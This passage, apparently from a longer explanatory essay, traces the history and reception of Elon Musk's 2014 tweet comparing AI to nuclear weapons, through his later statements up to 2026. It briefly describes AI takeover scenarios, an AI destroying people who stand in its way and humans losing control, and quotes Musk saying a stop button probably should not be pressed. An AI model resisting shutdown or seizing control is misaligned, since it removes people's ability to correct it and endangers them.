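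Gates and Altman recommended the book in 2015, so they could have contributed to its lasting fame but not to its place on the August 2014 list. The American tour also came too late to affect the list. The main possible reasons for the book's place on it are the tweet and the news stories about it, the July reviews, and the reviews in *The Economist* and *The Telegraph*.

The review in *The Economist* is a serious alternative to the tweet as an explanation for the book's sales. The magazine has many American readers of the sort who might buy a difficult book about the future, and its reviewer called this one valuable while admitting that much of it was speculation. The review appeared only a week after the tweet, so even weekly sales figures might not be enough to separate their effects.

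The book also had an audience waiting for it. On 31 August the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), a Californian group that had worked on the same problem for years, described it as "eagerly awaited" and announced an online reading group. Bostrom's talk at Seattle's Town Hall sold out. Some of these people would have bought the book even if Musk had never heard of it, and a small, committed readership can make a difference on a niche list.

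### Two other books that billionaires recommended

Musk's effect is easier to see with a book that had no other publicity. In July 2016 a Bloomberg reporter asked him what he was reading. He named *Twelve Against the Gods*, a 1929 collection of short biographies by William Bolitho, and said it was "really quite good". The book was out of print, with no new edition, reviews or author tour to promote it. *This Book Is Sold Out Because Elon Musk Is Reading It* (Huddleston, 2016) reported that the price of Bolitho's book on Amazon rose within hours from a little over $6 to $99.99, and that the stock then ran out. The English edition also seemed to have sold out at AbeBooks, Alibris and Barnes & Noble.

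It's hard to think of any cause for this except Musk and the article that quoted him. But Amazon had only about a dozen copies, so a dozen buyers could have cleared its stock, and sellers can raise a price sixteenfold after a handful of orders. The episode shows that some people will buy a book within hours because Musk likes it, but not that thousands will. He was also more famous in 2016 than in 2014.

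A recommendation Gates made in July 2014 gives a better idea of how much an endorsement can affect sales. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that *Business Adventures*, a 1969 collection by John Brooks, was the best business book he had ever read. The publisher had just released it as an e-book, which rose to second place on the *New York Times* list of non-fiction e-books. A paperback followed on 12 August. *Murakami Tops Fiction List with 'Tsukuru'* (Satterlee and Swanson, 2014) reports that it sold nearly 14,000 copies in its first week. The publisher's chief executive credited Gates's influence.

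*Business Adventures* shows that a billionaire's praise can put a book on a *Times* list through e-book sales alone, as Musk's tweet would have had to do for *Superintelligence*. But 14,000 is probably far too high an estimate of Musk's effect, because Gates wrote a whole article about a book of entertaining stories for a newspaper with a large business readership, while Musk only called a dense work of philosophy "Worth reading" before turning to the danger of AI.

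The tweet probably sold some copies in August 2014 and helped the book reach the science list. So much coverage, nearly all of it naming the book, is unlikely to have sold none. Without daily figures, it is impossible to tell whether the tweet accounted for most of that month's sales or only a small part. Its contribution to the book's later reputation is even harder to separate from other people's.

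### Musk's funding of AI safety research

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit headed by Tegmark, to distribute as grants for research on keeping AI beneficial. Most of the money was for technical work on AI and the rest for related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015), an announcement by the Cambridge centre.

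Musk attributed the donation to AI researchers' concern about safety rather than to his tweet. He had just attended an FLI conference on the future of AI, and many researchers had signed an open letter calling for work on safety. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the statement that Robohub (2015) carried, adding that he agreed with them. The book may also have influenced him. *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, an early 2015 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists it as part of his motivation.

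That supports linking the donation to the book, but not to the tweet. Musk had invested in DeepMind to keep watch on AI well before he tweeted about Bostrom. The simplest explanation is that the same worry led him to recommend the book in August and to pay for research in January. The publicity could have helped indirectly by making researchers more willing to discuss safety in public, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

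In July 2015 FLI announced 37 projects, with extra money from the Open Philanthropy Project. The projects included a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", according to *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, a news report on the Oxford Martin School's site. Another $1.5 million was for a joint Oxford-Cambridge AI research centre.

Some of the money therefore went to Bostrom's own institute. In *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the University of Oxford described a £1 million grant to the institute and its Cambridge counterpart, apparently the same award in pounds. Sandberg says the institute's researchers received a total of $1.8 million from that first round of FLI grants, and that the institute's funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*. Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for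 technical work on AI safety, and notes that people later used Musk's enthusiasm against the institute.

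## How the tweet became the standard source of the comparison

Others had compared AI with nuclear weapons before Musk, and at least one gave much fuller reasons. In the 2000 *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together. He thought they differed from twentieth-century weapons in that their products could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many," he wrote.

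Joy also worried that a small group might misuse the newer technologies with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and closely guarded information that a nuclear weapon takes. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had built the bomb in their own laboratories. He thought people might be able to build an intelligent robot by 2030, and it made him uncomfortable that his own work could lead to "the technology that may replace our species", which is more or less the worry Musk expressed in his boot loader tweet fourteen years later.

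Joy's readers immediately saw this as a ranking. In March 2000, The Register (2000) reported that he considered the three technologies more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. But he did not rank AI by itself, and much of his essay is about people misusing technology. Machines that pursue their own goals are only part of his concern.

Bostrom had made a similar comparison in 2002, long before *Superintelligence*. His paper *Existential Risks* called nuclear war and asteroid strikes "mere preludes" to the existential risks of the twenty-first century, but the comparison covered every future technology he was worried about, not only AI. The paper also lists the ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly die out, roughly from most to least probable. The first four are deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear holocaust, the possibility that we live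 in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down, and "badly programmed superintelligence."

In 2002 Bostrom ranked nuclear war above AI, at least as a cause of sudden extinction. He said the order was a starting point for discussion. He also listed superintelligence in another category, for futures that fall far short of what they could have been, so he may have thought AI's overall risk was higher than its fourth place suggests. Still, his list doesn't support the claim that AI is the greater danger.

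Neither text is convenient to quote. A journalist who cites Joy has to explain why nanotechnology is included, and one who cites Bostrom has to explain the list. The last sentence of Musk's tweet is five words long and makes sense without any background. The tweet also has a date and a web address, and Musk is famous. It probably helps that the tweet contains no argument to summarise.

Reporters were using the tweet as stock background within three months. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) reported a new warning and ended by recalling that Musk had already likened AI to nukes. Almost nine years after the tweet, Fortune (2023) quoted it to show that Musk had long thought AI needed oversight. Although Musk had asked for oversight on other occasions, people remembered the tweet, which does not mention it.

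### Musk's later versions

Kedmey was reporting a new warning, which Musk gave at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium in October 2014. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," Musk said, and he compared AI's developers to the man in horror stories who is sure he can control the demon with his pentagram and holy water. He also called for an international framework to regulate AI.

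At MIT he implicitly ranked AI above nuclear weapons again by calling it humanity's biggest existential threat. He hedged this too. *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, an article from The Independent on the Oxford Martin School's site, quotes him as saying "If I were to guess", followed by "it's probably that". But the article opens by quoting him, without either hedge, as calling AI the "biggest existential threat there is".

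In August 2017, while North Korea was threatening to fire missiles towards Guam, Musk tweeted that people who were not concerned about AI safety should be. "Vastly more risk than North Korea," he added, above a picture with the caption "In the end the machines will win". Unlike the 2014 tweet, this one was unhedged, but its claim was narrower, because one country with a small arsenal poses much less risk than nuclear weapons in general. *Elon Musk: AI Poses ‘Vastly More Risk Than North Korea’* (Segarra, 2017) also reproduced a follow-up tweet in which Musk said that governments regulate cars, planes, food and drugs because they can endanger the public, and that AI should be regulated too.

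On 11 March 2018, at the South by Southwest festival (SXSW) in Austin, Texas, Musk repeated the comparison without "potentially", saying, "Mark my words: AI is far more dangerous than nukes." An audience member had asked why he was so much more worried than other people in the field. Musk replied that self-described experts "think they know more than they do" and dislike the idea of a machine cleverer than themselves. He also pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, which went from losing to good players to beating a world champion in well under a year.

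Both Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk* (2018) and MedCity News' *Elon Musk: AI is far more dangerous than nukes* (2018) have that sentence, and both reporters were evidently in the room. The rest varies from one report to the next. The Irish Times (2018), whose reporter was there as well, has him calling AI "a far greater threat than nuclear arms". The fullest version of his reasoning comes from a weaker outlet, in Syrmopoulos's *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*, but it fits with the others. Put together, the argument goes like this:

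1. Nobody would suggest letting anyone who wants to build nuclear warheads do so. That "would be insane".
2. AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads, "by a lot".
3. It is therefore insane to have no oversight of AI. A public body should be able to see what developers are doing and confirm that they are doing it safely.

Musk said he would not normally argue for regulation, which gave his call for oversight some extra force. *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018), an article in SXSW's magazine, quotes that call but omits the comparison to nuclear weapons.

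The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Musk did little to support. AlphaGo showed that a program could improve very fast, but a program that is superb at Go is no threat to anybody. Musk was also not a reliable judge of how fast AI would progress. In the same session he predicted that by the end of 2019 self-driving cars would handle essentially all kinds of driving and be at least twice as safe as a person, which did not happen. He also claimed more than he needed to, since it would be reckless to let everyone build AI unsupervised even if it were only a tenth as dangerous as nuclear warheads.

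A bigger problem is that the analogy may not help much in deciding how to control AI. Governments can restrict warheads partly because the materials are rare and the factories are hard to hide. Joy's point about knowledge applies here, since software is far easier to copy than plutonium. AI inspectors would have to monitor something else, such as the large data centres that developers use.

The 2018 line was also less sweeping than it sounds. According to Syrmopoulos, Musk told the audience that "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, could put people out of work and produce better weapons, but that only digital superintelligence threatened the species. As in 2014, he was warning about a technology that did not exist, but readers could not tell this from the widely quoted sentence alone.

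### How the two lines get mixed

The 2014 line, "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and the 2018 line, "far more dangerous than nukes", differ only in their first word, so people confuse them, and the mistake can go in either direction. Global News' *Elon Musk calls lack of A.I. oversight ‘insane’* (2018), a video report from the day after the Austin session, restores the hedge in its summary, which has Musk saying AI "has the potential to be" more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

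In December 2025 the Indian technology site Digit also misdated the 2018 line, publishing a list of quotations that presents it as something Musk said in late 2025. The list joins it to a second remark, which comes from Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*. *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) reports that Musk was publicising the film on Twitter in April 2018. A reader of the list would think Musk had just issued an unusually blunt warning, when both remarks were more than seven years old. By late 2025 he had become much more cheerful about AI.

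Musk explains what he thinks the danger is better in the film than in either nuclear line. "AI doesn't have to be evil to destroy humanity," he says in a passage that von Aue quoted. If a system has a goal and people are in the way, he says, it will destroy them as a matter of course, with "no hard feelings". This is Bostrom's argument in brief. Ducharme reports another worry from the film, one in which the AI would do exactly what its owner wanted. Whoever develops superintelligence could become "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape".

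### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

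The word "alongside" helps in collecting signatures, because it allows both people who think nuclear war is a much likelier disaster and people who agree with Musk to sign. The statement is also clearer than the tweet about the kind of harm, because it specifies extinction, while Musk wrote only "dangerous".

The statement is short, has a date and is easy to link to, and many of the people who signed it know far more about AI than Musk did in 2014. It is a much better source than the tweet for the claim that experts take the danger seriously. But it can't replace the tweet as a source for the claim that AI is *more* dangerous than nuclear weapons, because its signatories did not say that.

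### Musk in 2025 and 2026

On 2 April 2025 Musk returned to his other metaphor. "As I mentioned several years ago," he wrote, it "increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". He left out the opening "Hope" of the 2014 version, its "Unfortunately", and the "just" that had softened it. Arena took this as a sign that he had given up, but in the same essay also found some awe in the tweet, which is so short that it could support either reading.

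In other remarks from the time, Musk seemed resigned but fairly good-humoured. In July 2025, when his company xAI presented its chatbot Grok 4, he wondered aloud whether such an intelligence would be good or bad for humanity, and thought it would most likely be good. Fortune (2025) reported that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, since he would at least like to be alive to see it.

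He went further in an interview with The Economist in July 2026. In a partial transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he guessed that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, and asked his interviewer to imagine chimpanzees in charge of people. He saw no way to stop any of this, and said his philosophy was now to "enjoy the ride". Even if there were a stop button, he said, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone.

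In the interview, Musk gave "a massive global thermonuclear war" as an example of what might derail the age of abundance. He had used nuclear weapons in 2014 to convey how dangerous AI could be, but now he described nuclear war as a threat to the benefits AI would bring. He still said the risk from AI was "not zero". The summary that accompanies the transcript attributes to him an estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that robots wipe out humanity, but in the conversation the interviewer brings up that figure, as something Musk had said before. When asked whether he still believed it, Musk talked about the heat death of the universe.

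He had also changed his preferred remedy. In 2018 he wanted a public body to oversee developers. In the same 2026 interview, according to Fortune (2026), he wanted the leading companies to talk every few weeks about safety and to review one another's most advanced models before release, rather than have the government review them.

Seven weeks later, Musk backed a slowdown. In September 2026 Amodei published an article urging AI companies to slow their most advanced work together, which he thought could add a year or two before models reached critical levels. Musk responded, "Dario is right," which Bates (2026) quoted in her headline. The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on ‘reckless’* (2026) reported that Altman also supported the call.

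Musk then reposted the recommendation tweet with the comment "12 years ago". The clearest account is Vesti.az's *Маск напомнил о своем предупреждении об опасности ИИ* (2026), a short Azerbaijani item crediting the Russian state news agency TASS. It gives the comment and the original tweet's date, 2 August 2014, and quotes the tweet with the word "potentially" included. Sputnik's *马斯克再次提醒：AI比核武器更危险* (2026) gives the same comment but describes the post as a reply to the old tweet, not a repost. Much of the early coverage came from Russian state media and so calls for some care, but there is little reason to doubt it here because the post was public and anyone could have checked it.

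RIA Novosti's *Илон Маск заявил, что ИИ может быть опаснее ядерного оружия* (2026) went online at 4:40 a.m. Moscow time on 13 September (9:40 p.m. on 12 September in New York). Musk must have posted before then, so the date of the repost depends on the time zone, as does the date of the original.

Headlines dropped the hedge again almost at once. RIA Novosti's page has two headlines, one in which AI "may be" more dangerous than nuclear weapons and one in which it is. Sputnik's Chinese headline has "is", although the article beneath it has "possibly". RT en Español (2026) put "more dangerous than nuclear weapons" in quotation marks but left out "potentially", as RT's English-language service had done in 2014. The unhedged headlines in effect dated Musk's 2018 statement to 2014.

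### Early warning or inconsistency

Readers who see "12 years ago" may conclude that Musk saw the danger coming, and some outlets told the story that way. The Pakistani outlet Express News, in *اے آئی کا بڑھتا خطرہ، ایلون مسک نے 12 سال پہلے ہی* (2026), presented him as having warned about the growing threat twelve years before, and reported his claim that he was thinking about AI safety even earlier. That claim is true, as his 2012 conversation with Hassabis and his investment in DeepMind show. He also asked for regulation in 2014, 2017, 2018 and 2023, mostly when few other business leaders wanted it.

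A warning about a potential catastrophe can be wise even if the catastrophe never happens, but the repost doesn't show that the comparison was correct.

Musk's critics object that he kept building the thing he warned about. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made an early version of this complaint in 2018, suggesting that someone truly afraid of AI would stop making self-driving cars. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (Morris, 2018) reports that Musk replied on Twitter that Pinker had failed to distinguish narrow AI, such as the software in a car, from general AI. That was a fair answer at the time, but it no longer answered the complaint once Musk founded xAI, which builds general AI. Gizmodo's *AI More Dangerous Than Nukes* quotes the 2014 tweet in full and calls his habit of warning about AI while developing it "a strange kind of cognitive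 dissonance".

Musk's defence is that somebody was going to build AI anyway. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google, which he thought had a near-monopoly. In the Economist interview he admitted that this had backfired. OpenAI's work sped the field up, and some of its staff left to start Anthropic, which he said was now in the lead. He said that every path seemed to lead to faster AI, so he could either be sad about it or "join the club".

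If powerful AI is coming regardless, a developer who worries about the danger might do better than one who doesn't. But every company can reason this way, and each one that does gives the others another competitor to fear. Allison Duettmann, a researcher at the Foresight Institute whom Preliasco interviewed at the 2018 festival, said that once some players are developing AI, all the rest have an immediate incentive to do so too. Musk has already tried the strategy once and reported that it made things worse. In August 2026 he explained again why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) could make no sense of the explanation.

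Musk is not the only AI company founder to have warned of the technology's dangers. Wright (2026), in *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies*, recalls that Altman said AI could "lead to the end of the world" shortly before he co-founded OpenAI.

Taken literally, the tweet doesn't conflict with running an AI company. Musk wrote that we need to be "super careful" with AI, not that nobody should build it, so the fair test is how careful xAI has been. The interview is harder to reconcile with the tweet, because someone who thinks AI might be worse than nuclear weapons would presumably want a stop button, even if he hoped never to use it. In September he supported a slowdown, which is easier to reconcile with what he said in July, since slowing down is not stopping and he had already wanted the companies to coordinate.

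Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its original non-profit mission, and the case went to trial in 2026. It is unclear whether anyone brought up the tweet at the trial. He wrote it more than a year before OpenAI was founded, so it could have served as evidence that he was already worried about AI, but it has no bearing on what the founders promised one another.
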